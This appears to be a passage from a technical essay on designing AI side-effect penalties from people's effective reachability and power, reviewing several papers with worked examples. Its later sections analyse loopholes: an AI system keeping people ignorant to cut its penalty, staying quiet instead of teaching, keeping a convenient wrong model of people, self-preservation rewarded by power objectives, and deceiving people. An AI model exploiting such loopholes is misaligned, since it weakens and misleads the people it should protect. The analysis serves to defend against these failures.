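Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people choose sensibly but have the wrong idea of what their actions do. Their method takes recordings of a person attempting several tasks with known rewards and looks for the set of rules, T, under which the person's actions would make the most sense. For task i, the value of action a in state s is

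Q_i(s, a) = average over s′ of [R_i(s, a, s′) + γ · V_i(s′)]

The average is over the next states s′ that the person would expect under T, and V_i(s′) is the value of continuing from there with the same noisy way of choosing. The method then works as follows:

1. Propose a set of rules T.
2. Work out Q_i for every task, using the same T each time.
3. Calculate how probable the recorded actions are if the person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q_i).
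4. Adjust T to make the recorded actions more probable, and repeat.

In practice, the program adjusts T and the Q values together and penalizes any inconsistency between them.

Using several tasks is important because, if the person only ever tries to reach one place, the method can explain everything they do by assigning them the belief that every button takes them straight there. This explanation fails once the same person presses different buttons to reach somewhere else.

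Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people whose beliefs they knew. In one test, the person moved a point around a plane and believed that it would stop as soon as they released the key, when it actually kept drifting. The method recovered this belief. In another, the person had mixed up the direction buttons on a seven-by-seven grid, and the estimates became more accurate with more tasks. They were also more accurate when the mix-up was the same everywhere on the grid than when it varied from place to place.

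The researchers then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and their actions made more sense under a slower version of the game than the real one. To help them, a program calculated where each action would have taken the craft in the slower game, then chose the action that would bring it closest to there in the real game. With this help, players crashed significantly less often and landed successfully significantly more often. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

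This shows that the estimate was useful, but not that the players held the belief. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would make the game easier for almost anyone. Someone who understood the physics but reacted slowly would fire the thrusters too late, and could look like someone who thought the game was slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people who know the true rules might plan with simpler ones because the true rules are too hard to think through. So an apparent false belief could be a limit on skill or planning.

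This matters for a side-effect penalty as soon as the AI system changes something. Removing an on-screen speedometer could hurt the players badly if they were wrong about the speed, but might make little difference if they were just slow to react.

The method also needs a compact description of what people might believe. In the tests with continuous motion, T had at most seven adjustable numbers, and for Lunar Lander the program chose among 100 random settings of the game's physics. Describing a person's beliefs about their own kitchen would take many more numbers. The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same while the researchers collect data, so it suits people who have already had some practice.

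### Inferring a computation budget

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume instead that people know the rules but stop thinking too early. In their example, someone can walk to a blue star or an orange one. When both are easy to find, the person goes to the orange star. When the route to the orange star is as long as before but harder to work out, they go to the blue one. A limit on how far the person searches can explain this switch, while noisy choice can't, as with the dead end hidden around eight corners.

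To estimate the limit, a designer needs recorded choices from a person, or from a group of similar people, and a planning program that can stop at any point and name the action that looks best so far. The probability of an action is then

P(a) = sum over budgets b of P(b) · P(a given b)

P(b) is how often the person uses budget b. The method adjusts these probabilities, and the person's wants if they are unknown, until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. Running the program once with the largest budget also gives the answers for all the smaller ones, so trying many budgets takes little more computation than trying one.

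Jacob and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, simulated people looked for exits from a maze with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. In the second, real people described one of three colors so that a partner could pick it out. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the partner would understand the description. The third used human chess games. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the move or the intended color. The alternative model in each row also has an adjustable number, but that number doesn't represent the amount of thinking.

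| Setting | Alternative model | Budget model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, simulated people | 20% | 44% |
| Colors, grouped by players' success | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Chess, grouped by players' rating | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The large improvement comes from the maze, where the simulated people planned exactly as the model assumes. The method recovered their budgets almost perfectly, but more than half of its predictions were still wrong, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to wrong estimates of which exits the people preferred.

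With real people, the budget model predicted hardly any better than the alternatives. When the researchers grouped the color games by difficulty instead, it did slightly worse, with 82.7% against 83.5%. The estimated budgets were sensible, though, rising with a chess player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. In the color game, the weakest players appeared not to reason about their partner, while stronger players sometimes did.

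A designer can use these budgets as evidence of which people plan further and in what conditions. None of the tests shows that the model correctly predicts how people's performance changes when a dead end is hidden deeper in the maze, which is the kind of prediction a penalty needs. Each estimate also describes a group of players, and a household robot would have far fewer choices to learn from.

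### Simulated users

A designer can avoid choosing an explanation by training a program to imitate people directly, as Jacob and colleagues did in part of their chess experiment. Their neural network, trained on about six million human moves, predicted 42.1% of moves without searching ahead. Adding a search with a fixed budget raised this to 43.6%, so imitation accounted for most of the accuracy.

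Chess suits imitation because nearly everyone is trying to win. A program that imitates ordinary behavior in a kitchen would learn what people usually do there. If someone dislikes olives and never opens the jar, the program wouldn't learn whether they could. The training data would have to record what each person was trying to do and include people trying things they rarely choose. A purely imitative program is also least reliable after the AI system has changed the room in ways the training data doesn't cover.

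A language model could fill some of these gaps, since it can respond to a description of a situation that nobody has recorded. The designer tells the model what the person has seen so far and what their goal is, then asks for the person's next action. A simulator computes the result, the designer adds what the person would observe to the description, and the process repeats until the simulated person succeeds, gives up or runs out of time. The average of γ^N over many runs estimates effective reachability.

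The description must contain only the person's observation history. If it mentions the code for cupboard B, the simulated person may dial it. Even when the description leaves out private facts, the language model still has general information, such as how a particular brand of oven works, and may simulate an owner who needs no manual. The designer can check for this by running the simulation with and without the manual and comparing how much the manual helps the simulated owner with how much it helps real people. Realistic dialogue can't replace this check, because a simulated person can sound confused and still choose the right dial.

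Heitzig and Potham (2026) take the person model as given and leave scalable estimation of their power measure to a companion paper. Better estimation algorithms would let a designer work out the consequences of a person model in larger worlds, but they wouldn't show whether the model describes any real person.

### What each error costs

A person is overrated if the model predicts more success than they would have, and underrated if it predicts less. The effect of either error on the penalty depends on what the AI system does. Suppose someone opens cupboard C 60% of the time with the list of moves and 10% without. The table compares the penalties for two actions, ignoring delay and giving this goal a weight of 1.

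| Person model | Predicted success with and without the list | Penalty for welding C shut | Penalty for throwing away the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60%, 10% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Overrates the person | 95%, 90% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Underrates the person | 20%, 3% | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Overrating someone is a milder form of the mistake in physical counting. It leaves the AI system too cautious about welding the cupboard shut, but lets it throw away the list with almost no penalty. Overrating is therefore more dangerous than underrating when the system might remove something that helps people, such as a list, a label or a tool.

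Underrating a person is worse when the system might make the goal impossible, because the penalty for destroying an option the person could have used is then only a third of what it should be. In a building full of visitors, for instance, overrating their ability to find the fire exit is more dangerous if the system might take down the exit signs, and underrating it is more dangerous if the system might block the exit.

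An estimate also underrates a person more over time if they are learning and the designer doesn't update it. Someone who opened the cupboard 20% of the time in January may do so 60% of the time in June. If an injury or illness reduces what they can do, an old estimate overrates them instead.

The two errors can also reduce a person's power by about the same amount. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI system that decides how many options to offer a person, each leading to a different outcome. Adding options makes more outcomes available but also makes a wrong choice more likely. When ζ is 2, their measure of power is highest at about e^β − 1 options, which is 6 for a β of 2 and 19 for a β of 3. If the system overrates someone with a β of 2 and offers 19 options, the person gets the outcome they want 29% of the time instead of 60%, and loses about 0.41 bits of power. If it underrates someone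 with a β of 3 and offers only 6, the person chooses correctly 80% of the time instead of 53%, but loses about 0.46 bits because 13 outcomes are missing.

### Testing the predictions

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that results computed with a person model carry over to the real person only as far as the model is accurate. A designer can measure this accuracy directly:

1. Sample goals in proportion to their weights in the penalty, including goals that people seldom choose for themselves.
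2. Assign the goals at random to people like those the AI system will affect, and pay them for succeeding.
3. Before each attempt, record the predicted chance of success and the predicted number of steps.
4. Let the person try, with a time limit, and record what happens.
5. Repeat with other people after making a change that the AI system might make, such as removing a list.

Random assignment prevents people from choosing only the goals they find easy. Step 5 uses new people because anyone who has already solved the problem knows more than they did before.

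An attempt that succeeds after N steps scores γ^N, and one that never succeeds scores 0. The average score estimates effective reachability without a model of the person. If researchers stop an attempt after 300 steps, it could have scored at most 0.05 with γ at 0.99, so the time limit has little effect on the estimate. With 100 people, the standard error of the average is at most 0.05.

Some goals are met even when nobody pursues them, so the designer should also check how often people assigned a different goal reach them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this comparison across a set of goals. If there are 20 goals and an average attempt happens to satisfy four of them, the chance rate is 20%, and a success rate of 25% would be little evidence of ability.

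The following numbers are made up for illustration. A model sorts 300 people into three equal groups by their predicted chance of success.

| Predicted chance | People | Predicted successes | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 22 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 41 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 56 |

If the predictions were right, chance would rarely move the bottom figure by more than 8, so a shortfall of 24 is clear evidence that the model overestimates the people it is most confident about. The differences in the other two groups could be due to chance.

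The designer should compare predictions with results separately for different people and different kinds of goal, because a model can predict the total number of successes accurately without showing who needs which options. For example, a model that gave everyone a 40% chance would have predicted 120 successes, almost exactly the 119 that occurred. The designer should also check how long people take. If they succeed as often as predicted but take 100 steps instead of 10, each success is worth 0.37 instead of 0.90.

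The predicted change matters most, because the penalty is calculated from it. Suppose the model predicts success rates of 80% with a list and 75% without it, and the actual rates are 76% and 45%. The prediction with the list is close, but the predicted loss is 5 percentage points and the actual loss is 31. A designer who tested the model only with the list in place would miss this error.

### Finding the source of an error

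When a model fails the test, the designer can find which limit it gets wrong by removing the limits one at a time. The designer randomly assigns new participants to four groups. One group gets no help, one gets the missing fact, one practices the movements beforehand, and one gets the plan. The model predicts the result for each group.

In another made-up example, a person has to find a code, work out a sequence of moves and then carry it out. Their actual chance of knowing or finding the code is 90%, of finding a working sequence 50%, and of carrying out the moves correctly 80%, so they succeed 0.9 · 0.5 · 0.8 = 36% of the time. The model estimates the chance of finding a sequence at 80% but has the other two numbers right. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that each kind of help completely removes the limit it addresses.

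| Help given | Predicted success | Actual success | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 36% | 22 |
| The missing fact | 64% | 40% | 24 |
| Practice | 72% | 45% | 27 |
| The plan | 72% | 72% | 0 |

The error disappears only when people get the plan, so the model overrates their planning. With 200 people in each group, the standard error of each success rate would be about 3 percentage points, small enough to see this clearly. If the model were wrong about two limits, no single kind of help would remove the error, so the designer would also have to test combinations.

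The improvement in people's results from help and the reduction in the error are separate measurements. In this example, practice raises success from 36% to 45%, so skill is a real limit, but the model already accounts for it correctly. The gains from the three kinds of help don't add up to the full gap between 36% and 100%, because the limits multiply.

Each kind of help must change only one thing. A written plan that includes "dial 4182" also gives the person the missing code, so it should read "dial the code" and leave the person to find it. Practice on the real puzzle may teach people the solution, and van Opheusden and colleagues found that practice at a board game improved planning. People should therefore practice the same movements on a different puzzle while someone tells them which tile to push.

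Motivation needs a separate check, because someone who doesn't care about the goal may ignore the fact, the practice and the plan. The designer can offer some participants twice the payment. If they succeed more often than the others, low motivation caused some failures that looked like inability.

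## Putting effective reachability into the penalty

A designer with a tested person model can turn the earlier formula for expected loss into a penalty by adding the scaling factor λ and the observation history h:

penalty = λ · sum over goals G of p(G) · max(E(h′, s′; G) − E(h, s; G), 0)

E is effective reachability, p(G) is the weight of goal G, and h′ and s′ are the history and state in the baseline. The calculation has five steps:

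1. List the goals and fix their weights before the AI system starts work.
2. Simulate the baseline, including what the person would have seen in it.
3. For each goal, predict the person's policy twice, once from the present situation and once from the baseline.
4. Run both policies with the AI system idle and average γ^N over many runs.
5. Subtract the present average from the baseline average, treat negative differences as zero, and add up the weighted results.

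The histories matter even when no object moves. If the AI system tells the person a wrong code for cupboard A, s and s′ describe the same room, and the whole loss comes from the difference between h and h′.

Random variation can inflate the total in step 5. Suppose the AI system has not affected a goal that the person reaches half the time, and the designer simulates 100 attempts from each situation. The two averages will usually differ slightly by chance. Since only positive differences count, this goal adds about 0.028 on average before weighting. The designer can prevent this by giving the simulated person the same slips and the same order of guesses in both sets of runs, so that the two averages are equal for unaffected goals.

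The designer also has to decide when to charge for a loss. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the AI system pays once, when it acts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead run the baseline from the start of the task, because the stepwise comparison gives a robot that has opened a front door no reason to close it. A loss then persists from step to step, and charging for it in full each time would make long tasks cost more than short ones. They weight every step before the last by 1 − γ and the last by 1. With rewards discounted as usual, a loss that lasts for the whole of a T-step task costs

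(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) + γ^T = 1

times its size, however long the task is. But this baseline brings back the risk of offsetting, as with the robot that put the vase back on the belt. For the overall weight, they take the highest value at which the system still completes its task, which is also a sensible starting point for λ.

### Capability and power

The most developed measures of what a person can effectively reach are the ones that Heitzig and Potham propose. In symbols, the capability C and individual power I of their 2026 version are

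C(s; G) = 1 if s is in G, and otherwise γ · average of C(next state; G)

I(s) = log₂ of the sum over goals G of C(s; G)^ζ

C is 0 if the world reaches a final state outside G.

Heitzig and Potham start from axioms and ask which formulas satisfy them. For C, they require that:

- only the probabilities of different courses of events matter
- C is 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal
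- C is 1 if the goal already holds and lower otherwise
- before the goal is reached, C depends only on the distribution of its values at the next step, and rises continuously as those values improve
- a possible outcome that two situations share doesn't affect which of them ranks higher.

These axioms require C to transform the next-step values, average them, and apply a second function to the average. Heitzig and Potham use the simple average multiplied by γ, which the axioms don't require, because it is the simplest form that works. They describe this choice as pragmatic.

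Under the axioms for I, power depends only on how many goals have each level of capability, rises continuously with every capability, and is unaffected by goals that the person can't reach. A goal with the same capability in two situations also doesn't affect which of them gives more power. These axioms imply that I must be an increasing function of a sum in which each goal contributes some amount f(C).

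Under a further axiom, shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one always increases power, so f must curve upward. If delaying every goal equally never changes which of two situations gives more power, f must be a constant times C^ζ, with ζ above 1. If total power over two unrelated parts of life is the sum of the power over each, the outer function must be a logarithm. With base 2, someone who can reach any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power.

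A ζ above 1 therefore favors reliable options. If someone's chances of reaching two goals change from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the sum rises from 0.5 to 0.82 when ζ is 2, but stays at 1 when ζ is 1.

Heitzig and Potham favor a ζ of 2 partly for its symmetry. A person who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits. If one outcome occurs whatever they do, they have 0 bits. If chance picks one of the k outcomes, they have (1 − ζ) · log₂ k bits. When ζ is 2, this equals −log₂ k, so full control and pure chance are equally far from zero. The symmetry is neat, but it isn't evidence of how much people dislike unreliable options.

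In a penalty, ζ determines how much protection barely usable options get. If someone has a 20% chance of reaching a goal, that goal contributes 0.2 with ζ at 1 and 0.04 with ζ at 2. For a goal they reach 95% of the time, the same change lowers the contribution only from 0.95 to about 0.90. A designer who worries about people with limited abilities should therefore keep ζ close to 1.

### What the person expects and what they get

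The 2025 version by Heitzig and Potham calculates two values for each goal. The first is what the person expects to achieve, given their beliefs about what other people will do. It also assumes they expect the AI system to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. The person's predicted choices depend on this value. The second is what the AI system predicts they will achieve, given those choices and how it and everyone else will actually behave. Only the second value counts toward power.

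For example, suppose an AI system can do task A or task B and gives the person two buttons. If it labels the buttons and commits itself to the labels, someone with a β of 3 presses the right one 95% of the time and has 0.86 bits of power. If it leaves the buttons unlabeled, the person expects the worst from both, picks one at random and has −1 bit of power. The labels alone therefore add 1.86 bits, even if the AI system would respond to the buttons in the same way without them.

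This separation is useful for a penalty because it handles false beliefs correctly. The worst-case assumption is less useful. Heitzig and Potham say they make it to encourage the AI system to commit itself, not because it is realistic. Someone who has used an unlabeled button every day for a year knows what it does, but in the model they still have to guess. A penalty based on this model would be too small if the AI system removed the button.

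The supplement to the 2025 version extends the measure to partial observability by making people's choices depend on what they have observed. But it calculates what they will achieve by averaging over the states they consider possible, which can hide a loss. Suppose the AI system secretly changes the code of cupboard A. A person who suspects nothing considers only states with the old code possible, so the calculated value for their goal stays near 0.99. The designer can avoid this by calculating what the person's choices achieve in the true state, as a history-state value does.

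The AI system may also be unsure what the person remembers. Suppose the person has 2 bits of power if they have read some instructions and none if they haven't, and there is an even chance that they have. Averaging the sums inside the logarithm, 4 and 1, gives 2.5, or 1.32 bits. The supplement averages their reciprocals instead, which corresponds to a sum of 1.6, or 0.68 bits. This lower value gives the AI system more reason to make sure that the person has read the instructions. Heitzig and Potham give these equations without testing them.

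### Turning an objective into a penalty

Both versions are objectives for the AI system to increase, so they reward it for giving people power they would otherwise never have had, and even for protecting its own existence so that it can keep helping. A side-effect penalty should only discourage it from taking power away.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 work shows how to make this change in a deterministic world. They begin with a reward for every possible future task that the AI system could still complete, which is smaller the longer the task would take. On its own, this reward gives the system a reason to take the sushi off the belt again, since a future task might need it. They therefore cap the reward at what the baseline would have allowed. If a task takes n steps from the present state and n′ from the baseline, the system receives

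γ^max(n, n′) = min(γ^n, γ^n′)

The agent gains nothing by making the task easier than it would have been anyway, so its incentives are the same as under relative reachability. If the person is unreliable, the designer should average over attempts before applying the cap. Otherwise a lucky run in the baseline and an unlucky run in the present would look like a loss.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the difference in a small grid where one agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for the others. If the first agent's reward depends on the others' average prospects, it moves the doll closer to most of them. If the reward depends only on the worst-off agent's prospects, the first agent moves the doll to shorten the longest distance between it and any of the others. If the reward counts losses but not gains, the first agent leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would leave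 one agent worse off.

The locked-door experiment in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version shows how much helpful behavior a penalty would give up. A robot shares a small grid with a simulated person who wants to reach a green square behind a locked door they cannot open. The robot doesn't know which square the person wants to reach, so it treats every open cell as a possible goal. Its reward depends only on the person's power, with ζ at 2 and γ at 0.99. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

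If a penalty replaced this reward, the robot would have no reason to touch the key. The door is also locked in the baseline, so leaving it locked doesn't reduce what the person can reach. Any reason to help would have to come from the robot's task.

The experiment is also weak evidence for measuring effective reachability rather than physical reachability. The person sees the whole grid, and the door is a purely physical obstacle, so a robot rewarded for physical reachability would have had the same reason to open it. The researchers didn't compare the robot with one that followed another objective, and the five runs used the same map and differed only in random seed. During training, the robot also received temporary bonuses for exploring, and the simulated person received extra reward for moving toward their goal. The result shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions from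 a power measure in a very small world.

A designer could also penalize any fall in I, but this would let gains on some goals hide losses on others. If someone has two certain options and the AI system replaces one of them with ten new ones, their power rises from 1 bit to 3.46, although they have lost something they could do before. To count the loss in bits, the designer can cap each capability at its baseline value:

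loss = log₂ of sum of C(s′; G)^ζ − log₂ of sum of min(C(s; G), C(s′; G))^ζ

In this example the loss is 1 bit. If someone has a hundred options they are certain to achieve, losing one counts as only 0.014 bits, so this version gives the most protection to people with few options. The loss becomes infinite if the person loses everything they could do, so a designer who wants to allow any trade-off must cap it.

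Heitzig and Potham also suggest using their measure to constrain an AI system that has some other task. The system could take only actions after which it expects long-term power not to fall below its current level. They warn that there may be no such action. The rule also compares the future with the present instead of with what would have happened anyway, so it could fail simply because people are using up their own options, for example by eating dinner.

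The last difference is whether the AI system's own help counts. C includes it, so if an assistant opens cupboard A for someone every day, that person's capability stays high even if they forget the code. The penalty treats the AI system as idle, so forgetting the code counts as a loss. Heitzig and Potham propose a compromise in which the world model gives the AI system some chance of breaking down at each step, which discourages the system from making people depend on it.

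### How many choices to offer

The best menu for someone with a β of 3 has about 19 choices when ζ is 2. This follows from the noisy-choice model, in which someone with k choices, each leading to a different outcome, has a chance of

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

of picking the one they want. Their power is the logarithm of k · C^ζ, which is highest at about

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the table compares menus of different sizes with the results of physical counting, which assumes the person never picks the wrong item.

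| Choices on the menu | Chance of getting the right one | Effective power, in bits | Physical power, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |
| 100, in ten groups of ten | 48% | 4.51 | 6.64 |

The limit of 19 depends on ζ as much as on the person's mistakes. If ζ is 1, power rises with every added choice, though never above 4.33 bits. If ζ is 2, people get the wrong thing from the best menu almost half the time, which few designers would want. For any reasonably high β, the success rate at the best size is about (ζ − 1)/ζ, so a 90% success rate requires a ζ of about 10.

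The last row of the table suggests that the AI system could help more by sorting the hundred choices under ten headings. The person then makes two choices among ten instead of one among a hundred, and their chance of success rises from 17% to 48%. This assumes that they know which heading to look under. The result also depends heavily on the noisy-choice model, in which a longer list makes mistakes more likely, whereas real people can find a familiar dish on a long menu.

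A penalty on losses favors keeping whatever menu is already there, while the power objective favors 19 dishes regardless of how many there were. Suppose the person is equally likely to want any of 100 dishes and the menu lists 19 of them. If the AI system adds the other 81, the person's overall chance of getting the dish they want rises from 10% to 17%. But their chance of getting one of the original 19 when they want it falls from 53% to 17%, so the penalty is 0.068 before scaling by λ. If the menu instead starts with 100 dishes and the AI system removes 81, the penalty is 0.137.

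### Asking for confirmation

People also make mistakes when they give orders. In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham consider someone who wants an AI system to do either A or B and says the wrong one 10% of the time. The AI system can commit itself to act only after the person has given the same answer k times in a row. If the answers differ, they start again. The person's capability for the task they want is

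C = γ^k · p / (1 − γ^k · q)

where p is (1 − 0.1)^k, the chance that all k answers are right, and q is the chance that the answers differ. With γ at 0.99, C is 0.891 if the AI system obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. Asking once is therefore best, and reduces the chance that it finally does the wrong thing from 10% to about 1.2%.

The recommended number of confirmations depends on how the formula counts delay. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version omits the delay of the final, successful round and gives two. With γ at 0.9999, the 2026 formula gives three, which most people would find irritating.

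Neither result holds for a penalty with fixed weights. Suppose someone orders the AI system to shred a letter. Shredding it makes the goal of rereading it unreachable, and the penalty for this is the same whether or not the person has confirmed the order. A designer who wants the AI system to ask first has to build that in separately.

### Three ways to weight a doubtful option

The earlier penalties for the two locked cupboards double if each goal has a weight of 1 instead of one half. The penalty for discarding the note for cupboard A is then 0.9702 under effective counting, or the full 0.9801 if the person would give up without the note.

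A designer could use effective reachability in at least three ways. If R is physical reachability and E is effective reachability, an option's value could be:

- **a cut-off:** R if E is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise
- **a graded weight:** E itself
- **a graded weight with a minimum:** E or 10% of R, whichever is larger.

The table shows the cost of five changes for someone who would try every code. In the last two rows, R stays at 0.99.

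| What the AI system does | Physical | Cut-off | Graded | Graded, 10% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discards the note for A | 0 | 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.881 |
| Destroys A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Destroys B | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.099 |
| Lowers E for a goal from 0.95 to 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lowers E for a goal from 0.51 to 0.49 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The cut-off is the easiest rule to check. The designer can print a list of the options that count and ask the person whether it is right, and an error in E does no harm unless it puts an option on the wrong side of the line. Useless options also add nothing to the penalty, however many there are. But the last two rows show the rule's main fault. A serious loss that stays on one side of the line gets no penalty, while a trivial loss that crosses it is penalized by almost the full value of the option. The AI system can also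 destroy an option without penalty once it has fallen below the line.

The graded weight follows directly from the argument about expected losses and has no such jumps, but it relies heavily on the person model. If the model assigns a 1% chance to someone opening a cupboard they would in fact learn to open, the cupboard gets almost no protection.

The minimum weight covers abilities nobody foresaw, for example if a neighbor turns out to know the code for B. It also brings back part of the problem with useless options. With the minimum, the penalty for destroying a hundred cupboards like B is 9.9, ten times the penalty for destroying A.

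Taking the larger of two values also hides small losses. Someone who knows only the first digit of a code has an effective reachability of 0.099, which is the same as the minimum. If the AI system makes them forget that digit, E falls to 0.0099, but the option's value doesn't change. A weighted average avoids this:

value = 0.9 · E + 0.1 · R

The penalty is then 0.080 for losing the digit and 0.108 for destroying B. The average is the expected value of the option if there is a 10% chance that the person will become able to do everything physically possible to reach the goal. We think this is the best default of the rules considered here, and the 10% should depend on how often people in similar circumstances surprise the designer.

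### Computing cost and the choice of goals

Simulation can take a lot of computation. With 50 goals, 100 attempts per goal and five actions to compare, the AI system must simulate 25,000 attempts for its own actions and 5,000 for the baseline before it takes one step. If a language model plays the person and each attempt takes 20 actions, that is 600,000 calls to the model.

The AI system can save time by sampling a few goals at each step in proportion to their weights. Because the penalty is a weighted sum, the average loss will still be right in the long run. This doesn't work as well for power in bits, because the logarithm of a sampled estimate is biased. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) also train a single neural network that takes both a state and a goal and estimates the value, so that the system doesn't have to learn each goal separately. A network that estimates values for a person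 would also need the observation history as input. It might smooth over the cases that matter, since a slip of paper is a tiny part of the room but can change a value from 0.01 to 0.98.

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 algorithm learns in two phases. In the first, it learns how the person would pursue each goal. The worst-case assumption makes this possible before the AI system has a policy. In the second, it learns the AI system's policy and the person's actual prospects together. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge reliably but are less sure of the second, because the policy and the prospects depend on each other.

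A noisy person model can also have more than one solution. If the person takes their own future mistakes into account, an action's value depends on how often they will choose it later, which depends on that value. In a two-state example with a β of about 0.275, Heitzig and Potham find three consistent probabilities of choosing the better action: 0.52, 0.59 and 0.72. A program that used one solution for the baseline and another for the present would report a loss even though nothing had changed. The designer can avoid this by starting both calculations from the same point, or by using the simpler model in which the person chooses as if they would act perfectly afterward.

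The 2026 version includes a shortcut that avoids listing goals at all. It treats every state as a possible goal and computes power recursively:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ · sum over next states s′ of P(s′)^ζ · 2^I(s′)

P(s′) is the chance the person gets to s′ when they try to, and the 1 stands for the goal of being where they already are. The shortcut assumes the person always knows which next state leads toward the goal, so it includes slips but not planning failures. It wouldn't count the loss if the AI system threw away the list of moves for cupboard C. It also produces a single total, so the designer can't tell which goals the person has lost.

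In most cases the designer will therefore need a list of goals. Simple goals may be enough in a deterministic setting. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that a system that leaves two vases intact can also complete a task that needs both. Simple goals are less likely to be enough for people, because someone who can manage each of two tasks 60% of the time will manage both only 36% of the time if the failures are independent, and less often if both tasks need the same hour or the same key. Important combinations, such as cooking dinner while looking after a child, should be listed as separate goals.

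The list of goals can also distort the penalty because, as Heitzig and Potham warn, some goals come in many more variations than others. If a list has 40 ways to arrange the cushions and one way to leave the building, the penalty would mostly protect a person's ability to arrange cushions. A designer can group related goals and give each group a fixed weight, divided among its goals. Choosing the groups still requires a judgment about what matters to people, and it is better to ask them than to rely on the number of entries.

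## When the AI system can change what people know and can do

If options that a person can't use count for less, an AI system might gain from keeping people ignorant or unskilled. It could throw away the note with the cupboard's code, then destroy the cupboard with almost no penalty because nobody could open it anyway. This is the most serious objection to using effective reachability, because the measure would reward the system for weakening the people it is meant to protect.

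### Splitting a loss in two

In the locked cupboards example, let the goal "A is open" have a weight of 1. With the note in the room, the goal's effective reachability is 0.9801, so destroying A at once incurs a penalty of 0.9801. If the AI system throws away the note first, reachability falls only to 0.0099, because the person can still try all 10,000 codes, and the penalty is 0.9702. Destroying A afterward adds the remaining 0.0099, so the total is the same.

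The totals match because the value in the middle cancels. If E₀ is the effective reachability at the start, E₁ the value once the note is gone and E₂ the value once A is gone, then

(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) = E₀ − E₂

The same holds for any number of steps. If the person's reachability rises between two losses, the total penalty is larger, because gains are not subtracted from it. The objection applies more strongly to physical counting, which assigns no penalty for throwing away the note. A system that only has to keep the person out of A can therefore throw the note away and do nothing more.

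The sum is correct only if the penalty covers every loss of knowledge, including very small ones. Suppose the person knows the code and the AI system starts opening the cupboard for them every morning. Each day without dialing gives them a 1% chance of forgetting the code, which is a loss of 0.01 · (0.99 − 0.0099), or about 0.0098. After a year, they have a 2.6% chance of still knowing it, and the penalties add up to about 0.96. But if the designer ignores any loss below 0.01 per day to avoid penalizing trivial effects, the total penalty for the year is zero.

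### What the baseline leaves out

If the person would forget the code within a month anyway, the do-nothing baseline includes the forgetting. The AI system can then reduce its penalty for destroying A from 0.99 to 0.0099 by waiting a month. By the expected-loss argument, the lower penalty is correct, provided that the person has lost the code for good. But the system might have been able to remind them in one step, and it now has an incentive not to. Using the starting state as the baseline would remove that incentive, but it would also penalize the system for the person's forgetting, which it did not cause.

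Failing to teach is a similar case. Suppose the AI system knows the code for cupboard B. Telling the person would raise their effective reachability from 0.0099 to 0.99, but a penalty does not reward that increase. Whether telling them also increases the penalty for later actions depends on the baseline, as the table shows.

| What the AI system does | Total penalty, stepwise baseline | Total penalty, baseline from the start |
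|---|---|---|
| Says nothing and later destroys B | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Tells the person the code and later destroys B | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Turns away a neighbor who was about to tell them, and later destroys B | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With the stepwise baseline, a system that may need to destroy B can lower its penalty by 0.98 by keeping quiet. Running the baseline from the start removes this incentive, but then the system can take back whatever it has taught with almost no penalty. We don't see a baseline that avoids both problems. Both versions penalize the system for turning the neighbor away, as long as the person model predicts what the neighbor would have said. So a penalty can stop a system from blocking people's existing ways of learning, but it can't make the system teach them.

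The loophole also stays open if nobody updates the person model. Suppose the neighbor told the person the code for B last week, but the model still records that the person doesn't know it. The penalty for destroying B is then 0.0099, when the true loss is 0.99. This could be an accident, but a system that maintains its own person model also benefits from the error, because it lowers the penalty. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world, leading to "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave.

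A designer can reduce the risk by having someone else maintain and test the person model. It also helps to assume that people may learn things when nobody is watching. If the model assigns a 20% chance that the person learned the code during an unobserved week, the penalty for destroying B is about 0.21.

### Useful lies

An AI system can also increase what people achieve by deceiving them. Heitzig and Potham say their system might do this, and give an example with two fully rational people who can each cooperate or defect. The table shows each person's chance of reaching their goal.

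| What the two people do | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 75% | 75% |
| The first cooperates and the second defects | 33% | 100% |
| Both defect | 17% | 17% |

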